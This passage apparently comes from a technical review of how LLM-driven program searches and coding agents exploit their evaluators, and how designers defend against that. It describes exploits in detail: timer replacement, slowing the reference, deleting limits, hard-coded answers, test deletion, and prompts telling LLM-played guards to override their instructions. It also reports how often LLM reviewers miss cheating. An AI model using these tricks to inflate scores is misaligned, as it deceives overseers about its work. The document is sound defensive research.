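The final test in `find_fault` compares the number of bins used with the fewest that could hold the items. Speed can be tested in a similar way, since hardware can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates this limit for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a format that takes two bytes per number.

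The result has 4096² entries. Each one needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product needs about 2 × 4096³ operations. The processor also has to read two matrices and write one. At the H100's advertised peak rates, the two parts of the job take at least:

`arithmetic: 2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations; 137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 ms`

`memory: 3 × 4096² × 2 ≈ 101 million bytes; 101 million / 3.35 trillion per second ≈ 0.030 ms`

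The GPU can compute and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger figure, not the sum. A measured time below 0.138 ms means something is wrong. The kernel may have skipped the work, the clock may have stopped early, or the kernel may have used lower precision than the task requires.

The calculation also limits the possible speed-up. If the baseline takes 0.2 ms, no kernel can be more than 1.45 times as fast (0.2/0.138), so one can reject a claimed tenfold gain without reading the code. Real kernels don't reach peak rates, and the lab advises investigating even results that are close to the limit. Only the operation count is open to dispute, because it assumes the standard method of multiplying matrices. Strassen's 1969 method replaces eight block multiplications with seven, which could in principle lower the limit by an eighth each time a program applies it. That might explain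 a time of 0.13 ms, but not one of 0.01 ms.

The check adds almost no overhead and requires no knowledge of the exploit, but it misses any cheat that produces a plausible result, such as a kernel that skips a third of the work and is timed at 0.2 ms instead of 0.3 ms.

### Limiting what the model may edit

A search can also damage its own evaluation when the model rewrites a file that contains some of the evaluation rules. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and harder to notice when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could edit only a marked block.

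The first case is Prism, a task in which a program assigns language models to GPUs as cheaply as possible. A rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. Referring to a missing variable normally stops a program with an error, but the new program caught the error and continued without a limit. It could then put two 60-gigabyte models on one 80-gigabyte GPU, for example, a plan that looks cheap but cannot run. The second case is Cloudcast, the data-copying task with the false 90% saving. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses routes, but it could rewrite the whole file, and it also changed which portions of the data the program sent.

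Neither change would have been possible if edits had been confined to the route-finding function or the placement rule. Confining edits also leaves the designer less to check, because the fixed code guarantees part of the result, as the skeleton does in FunSearch's bin packing. But a search that can't reorganise a program will not find solutions that need a different structure. Cheng and colleagues advise starting with confined edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs greater variety. Before making that switch, they say, designers should remove from the file any code that the search doesn't need to change.

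Marking the block that a search may edit has no effect unless some code enforces the limit, and OpenEvolve did not enforce it in the cache-eviction search. Google Cloud recommends comparing either the text or the syntax tree (the structure a compiler builds from the text) to verify that everything outside the marked block is unchanged. It is simpler for the evaluator to keep a clean copy of the file and insert only the candidate's block into it, which discards any changes made elsewhere.

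Neither method controls what the block does once it runs. Code inside the block can assign a new value to a variable defined outside it, so a candidate could raise the memory limit in Prism without editing the line that sets it. The evaluator therefore has to check the finished plan against its own copy of the limit.

### Protections while the program runs

Each of the following measures closes a different route from the candidate to its score.

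| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the candidate in a separate process that cannot write to the evaluator's files | Changes to the evaluator's data, functions or clock | Bad answers returned in the normal way |
| Keeping scoring code and expected answers where the model and the candidate cannot read them | Code fitted to a particular check, and copied answers | Guesses about how evaluators usually work |
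| Setting evaluation parameters at run time | Easier test data, looser limits, altered formulas | Anything that the evaluator does not set itself |
| Banning certain primitives (built-in functions and modules) | Reading files, inspecting or altering running code | The same actions by other means |
| Running the candidate twice on one input | Answers that depend on chance | Wrong answers that are the same each time |
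| Timing the candidate on fresh inputs | Answers stored during an earlier call | Shortcuts that work on every input |
| Varying whether candidate or reference runs first | Use of an answer left behind by the reference | Information that the candidate saves for itself |

Separate processes matter most for timing. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that KernelBench reads the time through an ordinary Python function, which any code in the same process can replace. If the replacement always returns zero, every kernel appears infinitely fast. The candidate can't reach a timer in another process. The reference and the candidate also need separate processes, because the speed-up is the ratio of their running times and a candidate can raise it by slowing the reference down. In one of the paper's tests, a program did this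 and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862.

Hiding the scoring code seems to help. Attackers who could read the code found that exploit twice, while a model that could not read it missed the exploit in all 49 attempts. Google Cloud recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model never sees. But Zhong and colleagues found many exploits without access to the scoring code, so an evaluator should be safe even if the model knows how it works.

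Setting parameters at run time suits searches in which the model must be free to change almost everything. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used a modified OpenEvolve to shorten the training of a small language model. Each program had to reach a loss, or prediction error, of 3.28 on test text as quickly as possible. The model writing the programs could edit any part of the code, including the choice of test text and the formula for the loss, so it could have met the target early by choosing an easier text or halving every error. Just before each evaluation, the environment inserted its own training data, test data, test sequence length and loss function, overriding the candidate's settings. It also blocked changes to the masks that stop a language model from looking ahead at the words it has to predict.

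Jin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the loss function rules out legitimate improvements to it, and they suggest that a future version might test whether a new function is equivalent to the old one. Even with this restriction, the best of about 900 programs trained in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Some searches do not need the restriction. AlphaEvolve could safely change the loss function while looking for faster matrix multiplication, because whether a multiplication method is exact does not depend on the loss used to find it.

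Bans on primitives are easy to add. Google Cloud suggests scanning the program's syntax tree for names such as `sys`, `os`, `eval` and `getattr`, and returning no score if any appears. This catches most casual attempts to reach the scoring code, but a list of names cannot cover every way of doing the same thing, and some legitimate programs use `getattr`. The ban works best as a quick first check before the program runs in a separate process.

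To detect answers that depend on chance, Google Cloud runs the function twice on the same input and requires identical output. (GPU programs may need a small tolerance, since parallel additions can happen in a different order each time.) Timed runs should instead use new inputs of the same size, because a candidate can store its first answer and return it at once when the input is repeated. The evaluator should also check the outputs of the timed runs, since a program could otherwise skip the work when timed. According to Google Cloud, a candidate that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.

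### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Designers tend to add these protections one at a time, after an exploit has spoiled a run. Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when people look for exploits systematically.

Zhong and colleagues began by auditing 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which AI agents work at a computer's command line. They told three leading models to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and did not show them the tests' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. For example, they read answers from unprotected files or replaced a system program with a script that printed the expected text. A language model classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts as cheating, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. They released the tasks and attempts as a dataset named Terminal Wrench. Because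 the models were told to cheat, the 16% measures how many evaluators a model can exploit, not how often models do so unprompted. The number of exploitable evaluators is the relevant measure for program search, since selection by score rewards an exploit whether or not anyone asked for it.

Zhong and colleagues use three roles to repair evaluators. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the evaluator to block whatever worked, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until three attempts in a row fail or it has run ten times. Individual tasks often had several independent weaknesses, so the hacker looked for another when one was blocked. The hacker could read the evaluator's code, to compensate for using a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash.

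The researchers then had stronger models attack the repaired evaluators without seeing the code. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro unaided | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 unaided | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
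| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro unaided | 39% | 17% |

The two benchmarks differ in how much evaluation code their tasks share. All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same evaluator, so a repair made for one task protects the others. The final evaluator for the first task consisted entirely of code that fixers had written while working on 13 other tasks. In Terminal Bench, each task has its own tests, and general repairs help less. An evolutionary search usually has one evaluator for thousands of candidates, so it resembles KernelBench in this respect. But the zeros come from attacks on a single representative task, and they don't guarantee safety against later models.

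Repairs to an evaluator can also block valid programs. For KernelBench, the solver was a fixed reference solution, which took less compute to run than a model. That solution never used `load_inline`, PyTorch's standard way of compiling CUDA code from within Python, so nobody noticed when a fixer blocked `load_inline` along with real exploits. A designer who tightens an evaluator should retest it with several valid programs that work in different ways, not just the reference solution.

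In the second study, *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues defended three live GPU kernel contests in which people and AI agents took part and the evaluation code was public. Their system, KernelGuard, combines fixed rules written by experts, checks against hardware limits, and a language model that reviews submissions. When the model flags a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes another fixed rule, which takes less compute to apply and is easier to audit.

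Over 32 days, the share of submissions containing an exploit fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard came into use. Changes in who took part or what they tried may account for some of the fall, and neither figure includes unrecognised exploits. Even at the lower rate, an evolutionary search with 10,000 candidates would produce about 37 programs containing exploits, and any one of them could take the lead if its false score exceeded the best honest one. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that new exploits, often harder to detect, kept appearing after it fixed the known ones, and it recommends carefully inspecting every high-scoring program even when all automatic checks are in place.

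## Scores that only approximate the goal

An evaluator can enforce every rule, keep candidates away from its code, and still rank the wrong program first, because it often cannot compute what the user wants. For example, a condition may have to hold at infinitely many points, but the evaluator can check only some of them. A controller for a real machine may have to be tested in a simulator, and a language model may have to judge an answer written in English. In each case the evaluator measures a stand-in for the goal, so a candidate can score higher than it deserves. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical searches partly to such stand-ins.

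### Conditions checked at separate points

Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. No valid function can have an average below 0. The evaluator computes the average exactly, but it tests the sign only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A candidate could return

`f(x) = 10 cos(20πx) − 9`

At every tested point the cosine is 1, so `f` is 1 and passes. Halfway between two tested points, such as at 0.05, the cosine is −1 and `f` is −19. The average of `f` is −9, and replacing 10 and 9 with 1,000 and 999 lowers it to −999.

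In the toy problem, gaps between tested points create false successes, but in other problems they can only hide real ones. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose zeros lie in a disk of radius 1. It holds that every point in the smallest convex shape around the zeros is within distance 1 of a point where the polynomial's derivative is zero. Their evaluator tested only some points of that shape, so it could miss a counterexample, but finding even one point more than distance 1 from every zero of the derivative would disprove the conjecture. A designer should work out which kind of error the gaps can cause before starting the search.

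One of Georgiev and colleagues' evaluators had an error that favoured the candidate. The group was testing whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a result by the mathematician Alexander Razborov, who proved how few triangles a large network can contain, given the fraction of all possible links that are present. Each candidate returned 100 networks in an idealised form. The evaluator plotted each network's share of possible triangles against its share of possible links, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath, which the search had to minimise. The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which no set of networks can achieve.

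The mistake was using straight lines, because the true curve bulges upwards between some densities. A network with half of all possible links need not contain any triangles, while one with two-thirds must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between, at a density of 7/12, the straight line gives a minimum triangle density of 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives 0.119. The search had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

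The repair used the known fact that, as the density rises, the minimum share of triangles never falls and rises at most three times as fast as the density. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and at each density it used the lowest of these lines as its estimate. In the example, the left-hand point allows 0 + 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 at 7/12 and the right-hand point allows 0.222, so the evaluator uses 0.222. This is well above the true value of 0.119, but the estimate is never below the true curve, and adding points improves it. With this score, the search converged to the correct curve.

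Without Razborov's theorem, the impossible area would have looked like a discovery. A new evaluator is therefore worth testing on a solved problem first, provided that someone has proved the expected answer. In a problem about the zeros of polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of the answer that Georgiev and colleagues expected. Their expectation was wrong because they had overlooked a consequence of the requirement that the zeros add up to 0.

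Another way to close the gaps is to restrict the candidates. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, a candidate could be any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and received impossibly high scores. The group would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals can be computed exactly as finite sums. The restriction need not weaken the results much if there are enough steps. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve improved a bound with a step function of 50,000 steps.

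### Rounding tolerances

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so an evaluator that tests whether two spheres touch or an equation holds has to allow a small error. That tolerance must be much smaller than the improvements the search seeks. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and an evaluator whose error could reach three millionths could not have confirmed that improvement.

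The direction of a tolerance also matters, because it is safer to lower valid candidates' scores slightly than to let invalid candidates score slightly too high. Another of the group's problems had tolerances in both directions. The task was to stack *n* blocks so that the top one reaches as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best overhang, in block widths, is half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The evaluator required the centre of mass of the whole stack to lie inside the table's edge by more than the tolerance, so rounding could not make a toppling stack pass. AlphaEvolve's formula gave the best overhang minus twice the tolerance, a negligible loss. For the upper blocks, however, the evaluator accepted a centre of mass slightly beyond its support. The evolved formula didn't use this slack, but another candidate could have.

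A theorem can sometimes justify accepting a small numerical error. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the record in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, Georgiev and colleagues could prove that an exact arrangement existed. They accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ without such a proof for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere where certain polynomials have the same average as over the whole sphere. They therefore describe those results as high-precision candidates and leave certification to future work.

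### From a finer check to exact arithmetic

The weakest remedy is to recheck the finalists on a finer grid. In a problem about the size of polynomials around a circle, Georgiev and colleagues saved time by sampling fewer points during the search than they did afterwards. In the toy problem, halving the spacing shows that `f` fails at 0.05. This works only because the search did not select on the finer grid. If it had, it could have found 10 cos(40πx) − 9, which passes on that grid too.

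Test points that are redrawn at random for each evaluation are harder to overfit. The function `f`, which is positive on only 14% of the interval, would pass ten random tests about four times in a billion, but a function that is negative on just 1% of the interval would still pass about nine times out of ten. Similarly, for conjectures whose truth doesn't depend on how the objects are labelled, the evaluator in Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) typically relabels each instance at random several times and counts the worst result, or one close to it. Bérczi ran about ten experiments per problem, partly to find and close loopholes between runs, and warns that changing the evaluator changes the meaning of the experiment. Scores from before and after a repair are therefore not comparable, and old candidates need rescoring.

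With a bound on a function's slope, an evaluator can check for negative values everywhere between the tested points. If the slope never exceeds 2 in either direction, the function can fall by at most 0.1 between a tested point and the midpoint 0.05 away. A value of at least 0.1 at every tested point then proves that the function is never negative. The slope of `f` reaches 628, so `f` would need a value of at least 31.4 at each tested point, but its value there is 1. The evaluator has to derive the slope bound itself because a candidate could report a false one.

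Interval arithmetic automates this kind of reasoning. It applies each operation to a whole range of inputs and returns a range certain to contain every result. As *x* goes from 0 to 0.1, 20π*x* goes from 0 to 2π, the cosine lies between −1 and 1, and `f` lies between −19 and 1. That range includes negative values, so the evaluator cannot certify `f`. The ranges can also be wider than necessary. For *x* between 0 and 1, the method returns a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, which is always 0. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces narrows the ranges but takes longer.

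A guaranteed score is usually a little worse than the best estimate. Georgiev and colleagues searched for the largest solid "sofa" that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. They moved the solid in very small steps and counted only the cells that were certain to stay inside the corridor. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, while they estimate the true volume at 1.84. They estimate that the better of two earlier designs has a volume of 1.77, so even the guaranteed volume is an improvement.

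Exact arithmetic removes rounding error. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used it in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* to certify an upper bound on ω, the exponent in the roughly *n*^ω operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. The school method has an exponent of 3. An earlier theorem turns any solution of a certain set of constraints into an upper bound on ω. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that looks for solutions, which adjusts nearly 7 million numbers and runs for about five hours on one GPU. The bound fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177, and about 60% of that improvement came from the researchers' own optimiser before AlphaEvolve modified it.

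The gain was small and many numbers were rounded, so the result needed a separate check. Dupont and colleagues rounded the solution to fractions and used exact arithmetic to recalculate everything that depended on it. Most logarithms can't be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction that could only make the constraint harder to satisfy. For example, the main constraint requires a total to be at least 8 log₂ 7, where log₂ 7 is 2.80735…. Using 2.8074 instead raises the requirement slightly, so any solution that meets it also meets the original. One other quantity, a maximum entropy, has no formula, so they replaced it with a proven upper bound, which also can only make the constraint harder to satisfy. The bound on ω therefore follows from the solution, regardless of how the program found it.

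Exact checks are slow, so searches tend to save them for the end. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used fractions. If most finalists fail the exact check, the search has been optimising rounding errors, and some exact checks have to run during the search.

An evaluator can also measure the wrong quantity exactly, in which case more precision does not help. One problem studied by Georgiev and colleagues, on sums and products of numbers modulo a prime, concerns sets that grow without limit, but the evaluator could only score finite ones. With primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better than the best known growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that this advantage came from the sets' small size and would not last as they grew.

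### Formal proof, and what it leaves open

Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. The aim was to use as few points as possible for every suitable prime, but the evaluator could only average the set sizes for many particular primes. They also obtained a proof that covers infinitely many cases.

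In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points for every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for the size and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared such formulas with the sizes they had computed for several primes. For one proof, they then used AlphaProof to produce a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

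The full sequence worked only for proofs with fairly elementary steps that Lean's library already covered. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof, which involved elliptic curves, was too difficult for AlphaProof in 2025. The researchers checked that proof and the five-dimensional one by hand.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Suppose someone formalises the three-dimensional result as "for every such prime, there is a set with at most this many points" and leaves out the lines. The empty set proves it, and Lean accepts the proof. If the definition requires a line in some direction instead of every direction, a single line is enough. These are the same kind of error as the missing rule in the bin-packing evaluator.

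Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Proving small test theorems about the definitions also helps. For Kakeya sets, one could prove in Lean that the whole space meets the definition and that the empty set and a single line do not.

### Simulators

Proof is rarely available when the score comes from a simulator, because no theorem guarantees that the simulator matches the world. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI agents in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through a wall at a particular angle.

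Learned simulators have similar faults. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom and evolved a controller inside the imitation. The controller found ways of moving that prevented monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Such a controller scores well in the imitation but fails in the real game. The search tends to reach situations that were missing from the network's training data, where the network's predictions are least reliable.

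Even tests on real hardware can give misleading scores. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved an electronic circuit that was supposed to produce a steady oscillation. The score rewarded any output that looked stable for 2 milliseconds, and the winning circuit earned a near-perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. A longer measurement, or a test in another room, might have exposed the problem.

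Staged evaluation reduces the time spent on realistic tests by scoring every candidate with a fast, rough model and only the best ones with slower, more faithful models. In a hypothetical example, a search produces 10,000 controllers. A learned model takes one second to score each, a detailed physics simulator takes a minute, and a test on the real robot takes an hour. Testing every controller on the robot would take 10,000 hours. Scoring them all with the learned model takes just under 3 hours, running the best 500 in the simulator takes about 8 hours, and testing the best 10 on the robot takes 10 hours.

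If the learned model has a fault, though, all 500 survivors may be exploiting it. The first stage should therefore also pass on some randomly chosen controllers and some that behave differently from the leaders. Comparing the scores of all these controllers at both stages shows how well the learned model ranks candidates. If the leaders' scores drop far more at the second stage than the random sample's do, the search has probably found a fault in the learned model.

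The later scores also have to influence the search. If parents are still chosen by the rough score, the search will keep producing the same exploit and the later tests will keep rejecting it. A candidate that scores 95 on the learned model alone should not displace one that has scored 70 in the detailed simulator, since the two numbers measure different things.

### Language models as judges

A language model can score things that ordinary code can't, such as the answer to a question in English. But a search makes so many evaluations that only cheap models may be affordable. Georgiev and colleagues had this problem in two experiments where the evolved programs could themselves call language models.

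The first was a guessing game in which a program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden mathematical function. It could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a model that knew the function but was instructed never to reveal it. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions to avoid rewarding luck or narrow specialisation. This required hundreds of model calls per program, so they used a very cheap model.

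At first the programs sent the model sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Then the search produced wordings that led the model to repeat the formula in its reply, and the best programs only became quicker at extracting it. The researchers then allowed only "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This kept the formula out of the replies, but the model's answers about complicated functions were often wrong. The evolved programs still beat versions that could not call a language model, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

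The second experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Choosing at random earns $70 on average. Three cheap models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

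The search soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83, because the models playing the guards could not reliably answer questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs manipulated the models by telling them in various ways to abandon their roles and answer truthfully. The most forceful version, worded as an override of the guards' instructions, earned the full $110.

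The evaluator therefore scored a program that evades the puzzle above one that solves it. Real guards would ignore the override, and the liar would still lie. If programs had to write their questions in a small logical language, ordinary code could play the guards without error, but the programs could no longer use free English. The correct strategy's low score was also a warning. When a correct answer is known, scoring it with the judge before the search shows how much of the score depends on the judge's mistakes.

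Candidates can also influence a model that only grades them. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and tries to cover many combinations of skills. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. In one experiment, the first model added comments describing simple code as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The archive filled with puzzles that looked varied but were not. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. That search also exploited the evaluator that scored its prompts.

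These cases suggest giving the judge as little text from the candidate as the task allows and restricting what the judge can output. Code should make every decision it can. A stronger model that took no part in the search can then rescore the finalists, which is practical because ten finalists need far fewer calls than thousands of candidates. A large drop in their scores would suggest that the search had exploited flaws in the first judge, and comparing the two judges' verdicts on particular answers would help identify those flaws.

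## Checking the leading programs for cheating

Output checks, isolation and exact scoring stop the exploits a designer has foreseen. AlphaEvolve's users also had an agent look for common loopholes in each evaluator before the search began, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, exploits still emerged often. In one case, the evolved program defined its own list type and changed what its length meant. Someone therefore has to inspect the leading programs, and should start while the search is running.

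### Why the audit cannot wait

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve and two other systems. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. Honest programs reached about 4,400, but a program that scheduled only three transactions got the top score, 21,277. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. The exploit produced the top score in only three of the 120 runs on this task, but Oved and colleagues excluded those runs because they had no honest program near the top to use instead.

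The three runs also inflated the overall result. Before the audit, the best of the three systems seemed to beat independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from scratch, by a factor of 5.06, but after the audit the factor was 1.02.

A late audit can also waste the held-out test set, the instances that influence neither the search nor the choice of winner. If the finalist is cheating, its held-out score is worthless, and the designer has to repair the evaluator, search again and test a new finalist. The same instances may no longer be held out for that test, because the first finalist's results on them could have influenced the repair or the choice of the new finalist.

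Auditing during the search can require little computation. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if it would have become the best valid one so far. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. A live search could run the same check on each new leader before using it as a parent.

Some searches produce very little cheating. *DarwinX* (2026) evolves the prompts, skills and control code around a language-model agent, and an audit of 370 successful runs flagged only two. Both were isolated shortcuts rather than behavior the agent had evolved. Without an audit, nobody could have told this result apart from the transaction scheduler's.

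### Warning signs

Nobody can read thousands of programs closely, so an audit needs signs that pick out the suspicious ones.

A sudden jump in the score is the most obvious sign of cheating. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write faster GPU code, responds to a jump in reward by giving a second model the new code and the three most similar cases from a database of past cheating. A real breakthrough can also cause a jump, so a jump justifies inspecting the program but not rejecting it.

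A score close to or beyond a theoretical limit is stronger evidence. In a common test problem, a program places 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, the radii have the largest total when they are all equal, which gives

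`sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.877`

A packing score of 2.9 is impossible, and a score of 2.7 deserves a close look because the best known packings score about 2.636. Where no theorem sets a limit, past results can suggest one. A real discovery could also exceed that limit, so a score above it should only trigger an inspection.

A running time near zero suggests that the program skipped the computation or returned an answer it had saved during the correctness check. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes some kernels that reused saved answers in this way.

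Constants that match the test data are evidence of memorised answers, but not proof. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found a program that contained eight expected outputs, including 3065193916293.725. It calculated every answer correctly and used the constants only to print answers with the number of decimal places that the tests required.

Suspicious code may never run, or may not affect the score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) therefore requires both that the code contain a known cheating mechanism and that the program pass the original evaluator but fail a stricter one. Failing the stricter evaluator is not enough, because a program that does not cheat can fail it for an unrelated reason.

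The stricter evaluator also has to use its own data. In Cloudcast, the data-copying task, some plans supplied false figures for the network's links, and the simulator used those figures to calculate the cost. Rerunning the programs reproduced the false cost. Oved and colleagues found the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. The exploit had raised one system's advantage over independent sampling from 1.05 to 1.08, an increase too small to stand out.

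### A reviewer inside the search

Small exploits like that one are a reason to review every candidate, not just those that look suspicious. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built this review into Vesper, a search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. After a candidate passes the evaluator, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A candidate flagged as an exploit cannot become a parent.

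Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem with 40 million tokens per run and two runs per setting. The reviewer always used the cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The table covers the settings where agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts. The last column leaves out scores above 3 from the searches without review.

| Model writing the programs | Review | Programs per run | Share flagged | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
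|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | above 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that review helped the stronger model's search, but the best valid score was the same with or without it. Review removed winning programs with absurd scores, as did the rule against scores above 3. When the agents could consult the database, the search with review did slightly worse, at 2.63110 against 2.63599. Review also used tokens that could have gone toward generating candidates, so the stronger model produced a quarter fewer programs. Review might help more on a task where exploits produce believable scores that a simple score limit wouldn't remove.

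The paper gives no error rates for the reviewer, which may have flagged some legitimate programs and missed some exploits. Its conclusion that more capable models cheat more is based on only two models and one task. Gabor and colleagues found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, although they studied agents solving problems alone, without evolutionary selection.

### How reliable reviewers and held-out tests are

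*EvilGenie* provides some of the missing error rates. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the test script and most of the test cases. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers or edit the tests. The researchers compared four ways of detecting cheating: held-out tests, language-model judges, a check for edits to the test files, and human review of whatever the other methods flagged.

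The judges read the problem and the final code. Gabor and colleagues tested them on 308 submissions from two agents, Codex and Claude Code, which had cheated in 12 of them. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions, so it was often debatable whether a program was cheating. Every judge missed two or three cases of cheating on these problems.

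The near-perfect record on clear problems is based on very few cases. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of these problems and Codex on one. The researchers only spot-checked submissions that no method had flagged, so the judges may have missed other cases.

Held-out tests added little. Across all three agents in this part of the study, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheating, three were partial solutions, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three partial solutions passed every test. A partial solution might solve small inputs correctly and return 0 for all large ones, which works if 0 is the right answer to most of the large inputs in the tests. Most of the file check's detections were cases where the third agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the test script after its correct program had already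 passed.

Held-out tests won't catch an exploit that works on every input if they use the same faulty evaluator. The program that schedules only three of 300 transactions would score equally well on 300 new ones.

Held-out tests are still the right tool against overfitting, which a reviewer may miss because a program can overfit without breaking any rule. *SpecBench* (2026) labels a change as reward hacking when it improves the public score but not a private one. This criterion detects overfitting but would miss an exploit that raises both scores.

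Judges do much worse without a record of how the outcome came about. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no such record. On a sample of 40 runs, the model was right 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the cheating and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. A reviewer therefore needs the evaluator's code and records of what happened during scoring, as well as the candidate's code.

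*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges that caught cheating usually quoted the offending code, such as an error handler that silently lets a test pass. Those that missed it often dismissed it as poor engineering or trusted a user in the transcript who had accepted the work. A designer can remove comments from the candidate program and instruct the reviewer to identify the lines that produce the score.

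Even a good reviewer will probably miss an exploit. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cheating programs among all 308 submissions, or one in six. If a search produced 26 exploits, about the number that Vesper's reviewer flagged per run, a reviewer with that error rate would miss about four on average. If its errors were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of catching all 26. A single missed exploit can take over the search if it has the highest score, so the current leader needs a second check by a different model or a person.

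### Whether reading the code is enough

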